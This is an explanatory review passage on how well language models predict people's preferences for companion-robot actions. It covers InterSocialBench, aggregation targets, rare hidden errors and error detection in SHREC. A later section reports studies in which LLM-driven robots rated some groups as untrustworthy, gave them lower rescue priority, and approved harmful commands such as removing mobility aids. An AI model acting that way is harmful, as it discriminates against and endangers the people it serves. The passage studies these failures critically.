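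The benchmark has 210 written scenarios about a companion robot at home and 18 actions the robot might take, such as offering comfort, staying quietly nearby or going to the charging dock. About ten of these actions are feasible in a typical scenario. 100 people each completed a questionnaire in Chinese covering 40 scenarios. For each scenario, they marked actions as appropriate or inappropriate, or left them unmarked, and chose the one they most wanted. Between 12 and 28 people answered each scenario.

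Seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each answered the same scenarios 16 times, with a different personality in the prompt each time.

The researchers looked for scenarios in which several actions would be plausible, so people probably disagree more about these than about ordinary situations at home.

### Acceptable, preferred and rejected

In the first scenario, the robot's battery is low and it has to move around for a task in about 25 minutes. Of 17 people, 14 marked docking as appropriate and 12 marked quiet companionship. These approval counts are fairly close, but 11 of the 16 valid first choices were for docking and only one was for quiet companionship. A model could therefore predict perfectly how many people accept each action without showing how strongly they favour docking.

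The researchers tested four simple ways of choosing an action. For the two voting methods, they counted the language models' answers and took the most common one. The table shows percentages of 3,830 individual judgements.

| Method | Person's first choice | First choice among its top three | Marked appropriate | Marked inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10.3 | 31.0 | 48.4 | 37.3 |
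| Most popular action in other scenarios | 15.4 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's votes | 41.0 | 68.2 | 81.5 | 11.7 |
| All seven models' votes | 39.8 | 71.5 | 82.2 | 12.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol chose an action other than the person's first choice 59% of the time, but the person had rejected only about a fifth of those actions. The person considered most of the others appropriate.

Choosing the action that is most popular elsewhere (second row) leads to more rejected actions than choosing at random, which is surprising because a similar rule did well on MANNERS-DB. The right behaviour depends heavily on the situation, so GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage must come largely from using the details of the scenario. These results support starting with a language model more strongly than the MANNERS-DB results did, although the researchers didn't compare the models with a predictor trained on the scenarios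 and human answers.

A model that gives everyone the same answer has limited room to improve. Always choosing the most popular action in each scenario would match 49.1% of respondents' first choices, about eight points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure is slightly too high, because the most popular action is identified from the same answers used to score it, about 18 per scenario. Matching many more first choices would require knowing something about the individual respondent.

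### Would the same person choose the same action again?

Each questionnaire repeated one scenario. Of the 99 people with both answers on record, 43 made the same first choice both times and 56 changed it. One person's choice is therefore an unreliable target for correcting a model's scores, since even copying that person's previous answer would often be wrong.

The researchers warn against treating 43% as a ceiling on prediction. Each person repeated only one scenario, so the researchers can't tell whether people's preferences changed, the context influenced them, or they weren't paying attention. The figure also has a sampling error of about five percentage points.

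There is a mathematical reason for caution too. Suppose someone would choose docking 60% of the time and each of two other actions 20% of the time. If their two answers are independent, the chance that they match is $0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.44$. But a predictor that always says "docking" would be right 60% of the time. In general, if $p_k$ is the chance that the person chooses action $k$,

$$\sum_k p_k^2 \;\le\; \max_k p_k \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

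The left side is the chance of a repeated answer, and the middle is the accuracy of the best possible predictor. A repeat rate of 43% would put that accuracy between 43% and 66%. This range is only rough, but it suggests that predicting each person's answer individually could beat the 49.1% accuracy of giving everyone the same answer, while still missing many first choices.

People seem to be least consistent when the question is contentious. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions which of two patients should get a kidney. In cases where participants disagreed, individuals departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. In the second study's three uncontroversial cases, they did so 1% of the time or less. These rates aren't directly comparable with results from *InterSocialBench*, where people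 chose from about ten actions instead of two.

### The models' narrower range of answers

With the number of answers matched, people gave an average of 4.68 different first choices per scenario, while the models averaged between 2.06 and 3.46. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 2.52, even though its 16 answers came from prompts with 16 different personalities.

The researchers say they would need to repeat the same prompt many times to find out what the personalities contributed. Evidence from surveys suggests they may not contribute much. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, gave two open models descriptions of American survey respondents and asked them to predict those people's answers. The descriptions did not clearly improve the predictions overall and often made them worse.

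Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because different models can give very similar answers, as *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found for open-ended questions. In *InterSocialBench*, pooling all seven models matched slightly fewer first choices than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. The pool did better on the top three, perhaps only because of how actions without votes were ranked. GPT-5.6 Sol's votes covered only two or three actions in a typical scenario, so its third place must often have gone to an action with no votes, chosen by its position in the list.

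A narrow range is sometimes fine, since the robot can only do one thing at a time. If 60% of people want docking, always docking satisfies more of them than docking 60% of the time and doing something else otherwise. A narrow range is a problem when developers use the votes to estimate how many people want each action. If all 16 votes go to docking, multiplying or rescaling them leaves quiet companionship at zero. Developers would first have to add a small number of votes to every feasible action. With ten actions and one extra vote each, docking would have 17 of 26 votes, or 65%, and each alternative would have about 4%.

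The models' overall mix of behaviour also differed from people's. Quiet presence made up 15.4% of human choices but 17.9% to 32.6% of the models'. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol chose social contact much less often than people did. Human answers could help correct these tendencies, but the best model to start from depends on the goal. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the most common human choice in each scenario more often than any other model, 58.2% of the time, but its overall mix of behaviour was the second furthest from people's.

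### Four targets for a correction

Suppose someone comes home upset and starts working. Ten people rate four possible robot actions on a scale from 1 to 5. We count a rating of 1 or 2 as a rejection, and each rater's highest-rated action as their first choice. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Action | First four people | Next three | Last three | Mean | First choices | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
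| Offer comfort | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.9 | 4 | 6 |
| Ask if they want to talk | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Stay quietly nearby | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the room | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 7 |

A robot that follows the mean rating asks if the person wants to talk. The most common first choice, picked by four people, is to offer comfort. Staying quietly nearby has the fewest rejections. If the person who came home is one of the last three, they would choose for the robot to leave. Even if a language model predicted all ten people's ratings perfectly, those ratings wouldn't determine which of the four actions the robot should take.

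The real docking scenario could also produce a split. Docking had the most first choices, but two people rejected it. Five people either rejected quiet companionship or left it unmarked. If at most one of them rejected it, a robot that minimizes rejections would rank companionship above docking.

#### The mean rating

Most of the corrections described so far target the mean rating. The mean reflects how strongly people feel, and averaging partly cancels random errors in individual ratings. But using the mean assumes that one person's 4 means the same as another's, and it can override objections. In the party example, asking has the highest mean although three out of ten people don't want the robot to ask.

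#### The majority choice

When the robot knows nothing about the person, the most common first choice is the one most likely to be exactly what they want. Using it also avoids comparing people's rating scales. However, it often lacks majority support. The most common choice in *InterSocialBench* had an average of 51.5% support per scenario, and in the invented example it has only 40%, with six people rejecting it.

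Which action comes first can also depend on how developers divide up the actions. If they replaced "offer comfort" with "say something kind" and "play soothing music", the four people who chose comfort might split two and two. Asking and leaving would then tie for first with three votes each, even though nobody had changed their mind about comfort.

#### The individual's choice

If only one person is affected, their own preference is the natural target, and StARS shows that earlier ratings can help predict it. But that preference may change, and it doesn't determine what the robot should do when people in the room disagree.

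Describing a person to a language model is an alternative to collecting that person's ratings. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) asked ten people, mainly from a Chinese cultural background, to choose between five reasonable robot actions in each of 1,800 scenes. They then told 18 open models about each person's traits, such as personality, empathy and trust in robots. Every model's overall score rose, by 2 to 17 points out of 100.

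Those gains are probably overstated, because the researchers reported the best of ten descriptions for each person and model, chosen after seeing the results. The full description wasn't always the best, and for some people it made a model's predictions worse.

The scoring also favours a model that names several actions. Half the score measures how closely the model's selection overlaps with the person's, and the other half depends only on whether it includes at least one action they chose. People chose an average of 2.24 actions out of five, so naming all five every time would score roughly 77 to 81, higher than the 74.8 the best model scored with its chosen descriptions. Some of the improvement could therefore come from naming more actions instead of predicting the person's choices more accurately.

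A model may also fail to act on a preference it has been given. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested household-robot planners in scenes where values such as autonomy and efficiency conflict. When the prompt prioritized a value that went against a model's usual preference, the model chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average. An explicit rule outside the language model might enforce a person's clear refusal more reliably.

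#### The action fewest people reject

Avoiding rejected actions, like following the lowest score in the room, protects anyone who objects. It makes most sense when mistakes have serious consequences or the robot doesn't know who is present, but it can make the robot too passive. In the example, staying quietly nearby is nobody's first choice, and seven people would rather the robot did something to help.

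*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in training chatbots on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Under idealised conditions, a standard training method ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. This tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over ones that some people strongly support and others strongly oppose, and critics of the equivalent voting rule say it rewards blandness. Such training might be one reason the models in *InterSocialBench* favour quiet presence, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

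#### Combining the targets

A household robot could use rejections to rule out actions and preferences to choose among the rest. If developers excluded any action that more than three of the ten people rejected, the robot could still ask or stay quietly nearby, and asking would have the higher mean. If the person who came home is alone and known to want the robot to leave, their preference should override what the other nine would want in their place.

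This approach needs separate predictions of what people prefer and what they reject, because someone who is unlikely to choose an action first may not object to it. *InterSocialBench* has both kinds of judgement, but the researchers didn't test any correction method on it. They could correct the models' votes using four fifths of the scenarios, then test how well the corrected votes predict first choices and rejections in the rest. The benchmark has no ratings from 1 to 5, so testing the mean rating as a target would require new ratings or a substitute, such as approvals minus rejections.

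## Errors that average agreement does not reveal

Developers usually judge a correction by its average error over many scenes, whichever target they choose. A robot can have a low average error and still make a serious mistake in a few scenes.

### A large error in a few scenes

Suppose a corrected score has an RMSE of 1.20, except that it is a further 2 points too high in the 2% of scenes where a child is standing next to hot food. If the extra error is unrelated to the ordinary error, the squares add up:

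$$\sqrt{1.20^2 + 0.02 \times 2^2} = \sqrt{1.52} \approx 1.23$$

Few readers of a results table would notice the difference. Even with 1,000 test ratings, an RMSE of this size has a sampling error of nearly 0.03, so the increase could easily be chance. The RMSE in the dangerous scenes alone is $\sqrt{1.44 + 4} = 2.33$, but readers will see this only if the researchers report those scenes separately.

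Training also puts little weight on this error, since removing it completely would cut the mean squared error by only 5%. Lowering the ordinary error from 1.20 to 1.17 would reduce the mean squared error by about as much, and every rated scene provides data for doing so. If the scores are otherwise right on average, a correction that learns one shift for all scenes would lower each score by 0.04 points, leaving 1.96 of the extra 2 points in place.

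A more flexible correction could learn to treat a child near hot food differently, but it needs examples of such scenes. If a new household rates five random scenes, there is a 90% chance that none is of this kind. Even 100 random scenes would include only two on average. Developers can deliberately collect ratings of dangerous scenes and give errors on them more weight in training, but they first have to know which scenes to look for. Zhang and Soh found the personal-space errors by reading individual failures, and the RMSE did not reveal them.

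### Enjoying a conversation that feels strange

An average over several questions can hide a failure, just as an average over scenes can. In their study of older adults talking to a robot, Lockwood and colleagues rewrote a questionnaire from the robot's point of view, so that "I enjoyed talking with the robot" became "The human appeared to enjoy talking with me".

The models' ratings correlated with people's enjoyment, their interest (0.34 to 0.67) and, less reliably, their satisfaction (0.18 to 0.65). The researchers call the reversed result on comfort the "strangeness failure". Seven people had found the conversation both enjoyable and very strange, and the models rated all seven as comfortable.

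Asking a model again wouldn't expose the problem, because its repeated ratings were nearly identical. The agreement on enjoyment may also be less impressive than it looks, because VADER, a simple program that scores how positive a text's words are, did about as well as the language models, with a correlation of 0.67 on enjoyment and 0.56 on satisfaction.

To check the reversal, the researchers had GPT-4o write conversations that ranged from hostile to happy. As the mood improved, the models' ratings rose on four questions and fell on strangeness, and the researchers count this as replicating the reversal. But a hostile conversation is stranger than a happy one, so if the researchers compared raw strangeness ratings, as their description suggests, the models' answers were sensible.

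The live test avoids this problem, although it involved only four members of the researchers' laboratory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran a small Nao robot and rated each conversation. The fourth person's ratings below follow from the published averages.

| Person | Topic | Strangeness, person's rating | Strangeness, model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether software is like a soul | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | Souls and consciousness | 5 | 1 |
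| 3 | A difficult day, fears and happiness | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | A bad day, then a guessing game | 2 | 2 |

When the fourth person lost patience and said they didn't want to talk any more, the model did lower its rating of enjoyment from 4 to 2 and raise its rating of strangeness from 1 to 3. But it didn't detect unease in people who kept talking with interest.

A correction that flipped the scale would turn the model's four ratings into 5, 5, 5 and 4. The first two ratings would then be exactly right, and the RMSE would fall from 2.87 to 1.80, but it would wrongly rate the third and fourth people as very uneasy. Always answering 3.5 would give an even lower RMSE of 1.50.

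More ratings from outsiders probably wouldn't help much, because someone reading the transcript can't see unspoken unease either. Ratings from the people in the conversation would help, since only they know how it felt. But repeatedly asking people whether the robot seems strange may make it seem stranger, and they may be too polite to say yes. Lockwood and colleagues suggest measuring gaze, distance or bodily signs of stress instead. That is plausible, but it means more surveillance in the home. They tested only substitutes for these signals, adding emotion labels and computer-generated faces to the transcripts, which didn't fix the ratings.

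A fixed rule can't detect discomfort, but it can limit the harm when a robot misses it. For example, a rule could say that a conversation seeming to go well is not enough reason for the robot to come closer. The robot would then also keep its distance from some people who would have liked it nearer.

### Noticing a robot's own mistakes

A robot might make up for bad scores by noticing when it has done something wrong. In *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used about 400 videos of real conversations with a robot to test whether language models can notice such mistakes. The robot, Jibo, sits on a table and can talk and turn its head but can't move around. In one study it exchanged personal stories with people, and in two others it coached college students on their wellbeing.

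Research assistants marked moments when Jibo behaved well or badly, gave their reasons, and suggested what it should have done. In one video, the person leaves the room and Jibo carries on with face recognition. In another, Jibo asks how things are going, gets a flat "ok", and answers "sweet".

The researchers then gave clips to 18 models and model variants. In some tasks, the models judged whether Jibo had made a social error. In others, the researchers told the models that it had, and asked them to choose the right reason or alternative from five options. People did the same tasks for comparison. The table shows accuracy for models that received video frames as well as the transcript.

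| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with examples | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an error? | 50% | 40% | 40% | 77% | 50% |
| Error, good behaviour or neither? | 26% | 29% | 29% | 57% | 50% |
| Why was it an error? | 39% | 55% | 49% | 63% | 20% |
| What should the robot have done? | 39% | 48% | 45% | 54% | 20% |

Half the clips in the second task contained an error, so always guessing "error" would be right half the time. No model in the study came close to that, and the best, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 32%. It was also the best on the yes-or-no question, at 55%.

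The models were much better at explaining an error once the prompt had told them there was one, but a robot in a home gets no such hint. The wrong options on the last two tasks came from different kinds of error, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the right option easier to pick out.

Adding examples to GPT-4o's prompt raised its accuracy on reasons by 16 points but lowered its accuracy on noticing errors by 10. Its average accuracy over the four tasks rose from about 39% to 43%, so a developer who looked only at the average could miss the drop in noticing errors.

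These results don't show what the latest models can do, since the newest one tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The image-based models also received only 15 still frames from each clip, which makes pauses and interruptions hard to judge. Turn-taking problems were among the errors that models were worst at detecting.

More ratings look like an affordable remedy here. By the researchers' estimate, the labelling took about 180 hours and cost 3,200 dollars. They didn't train a model on the labels, so we don't know how much that would help. Even accuracy as good as people's might not be enough if errors are rare. Suppose a model correctly classifies 77% of moments with an error and 77% of moments without one, and 5% of moments contain an error. Then the share of its alarms that are correct is

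$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.77}{0.05 \times 0.77 + 0.95 \times 0.23} \approx 15\%$$

A robot that apologised at every alarm would usually be apologising for nothing.

The labels came from trained observers, although the study defines an error partly by what a user expects and the people talking to Jibo could have said which moments bothered them. The two observers who watched each video agreed on 91% of the moments they had both marked, so the labels are consistent, but the users might not have agreed with them. The tests also used only moments on which the observers agreed, which leaves out the most debatable ones. User feedback would have gaps too, because someone who has left the room in annoyance is no longer there to give it.

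A rule that stops Jibo from talking when nobody is in view would have caught the first mistake without any social judgement, though it would also interrupt a session with someone listening from the kitchen. It is hard to think of a rule that would have caught "sweet".

### Different answers for different people

A model can also be accurate about most people but consistently wrong about a few. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested this with prompts that change only the description of a person. The *International Journal of Social Robotics* published the paper in 2025.

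The researchers wrote 16 prompts for tasks a robot might face. In nine, the model had to choose an answer about one person, such as how far away to stand, how much to trust them in a factory, or how urgently to rescue them. The trust prompt ends "My trust on <person> is", and the options are low, medium and high. In the other seven, it chose between two people, for example whom to ask to carry a heavy box or take notes in a meeting. Because a model may favour whoever is named first, the researchers swapped the order and averaged the results.

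They filled in the blanks with descriptions of people by gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age, and compared the probabilities the model gave each option. The starting scores come from the same kind of probabilities, so a bias in those probabilities could carry over into the scores.

The models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people as untrustworthy, but not "european" or "able-bodied" people. The researchers deliberately included some stigmatising terms because users will sometimes say them to a robot that accepts free-form speech. Promptfoo's *LLM Robot Bias & Violence* (2024), an entry in a database of language model vulnerabilities, also reports that some groups received a lower rescue priority.

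Researchers also tested whether the models would accept harmful instructions. According to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, every model was prone to discrimination and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The approved commands included dangerous, violent or unlawful acts, such as taking away people's mobility aids. The researchers conclude that language models should run robots only when doing so is safe, effective and just, and call for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

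The models tested are old; Promptfoo's list includes GPT-4, Llama 2 and text-davinci-003, which was also one of the two models Zhang and Soh used for their starting scores. Models from 2026 may answer differently, so anyone building a robot now would need to run the prompts again. The tests also used only text, and a complete robot might have safeguards that the model lacks.

Failing a model for approving "at least one" harmful command is a very different standard from averaging its scores. A model could refuse 99% of harmful commands and still fail, which seems right when the remaining 1% includes taking someone's wheelchair. But this standard does not measure how often failures happen. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. So 3,000 tests without a failure would support a rate below 1 in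 1,000, and a robot that made 100 similar decisions a day could still fail about every ten days. The model would also have to be certified again whenever developers changed it.

A rule outside the score is an attractive way to prevent discrimination because the law already forbids treating people worse on grounds such as disability, whatever most raters think. The simplest rule removes personal characteristics from the prompt. But any images given to the model would still reveal many of them, and the robot needs some of this information. For example, it has to know that someone uses a wheelchair so that it can leave them enough room. Another option is to score the scene twice, changing only the person's description, and reject the result if the scores differ. This would catch a model that rates people of one nationality as less trustworthy than those of another, but it would also flag a sensible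 decision to rescue a small child first.

A rule against harmful commands works better when it restricts the robot's movements rather than people's wording, since people can rephrase a request. "Never move a wheelchair unless its user asks" applies to every phrasing, though the robot has to recognise who the user is. Azeem and colleagues also raise the possibility of approving robots only for specific settings when nobody can show that they are safe in general.

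None of these rules helps if the robot fails to detect someone. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which software for detecting people was more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. If the detector misses a child, the scene features will omit that child, and even a perfect correction will produce a score for a scene without them.

### When the raters are prejudiced too

Corrections treat human ratings as the standard, but raters have prejudices of their own. Suppose the model scores an action $g_m$ points lower when it involves a person from some group, and raters score it $g_h$ points lower, in scenes where there is no good reason for a difference. If the ratings get a weight of $w$, the gap after correction is

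$$g = (1-w)\,g_m + w\,g_h$$

In the vacuuming example, three ratings had two thirds of the weight. With that weight, if raters score starting a conversation with deaf guests 0.6 points lower than with other guests and the model gives both the same score, the correction creates a gap of 0.4 points. If the model's own gap is 1.2 points, the correction reduces it to 0.8.

The measured error can fall in both cases, because researchers calculate it against the same raters. More ratings reduce the noise in the average, but both gaps move toward 0.6, not zero. We don't know how large such gaps are among the raters in MANNERS-DB, so this is a reason to check for them, not evidence that existing corrections are biased.

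Raters can also mislead a correction without being prejudiced. Azeem and colleagues point out that some blind people arrange their belongings carefully so that they can find them, and a robot that tidies could disrupt this. Sighted raters looking at a cluttered room might reasonably call tidying very appropriate. The score should differ between people in this case, so requiring equal scores would preserve the mistake. Lee and colleagues make a related point about their own labels. Conversational norms vary with culture and with neurodivergent ways of communicating, so a model trained on SHREC may learn its observers' standards instead of a rule that holds for everyone.

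Adding the people affected to the pool of raters is not enough to reveal these errors, because a small group barely changes the average. If 2% of raters are blind and rate tidying 1 while everyone else rates it 4, the average is 3.94. Developers would have to collect and report these ratings separately, and give them priority in the scenes they concern. This would be a lot of work for a small group of people, who may not agree with one another. Some blind people will be happy for a robot to tidy as long as it puts everything back in the same place. A robot in a particular home would do better to ask the person who lives there before it moves anything.
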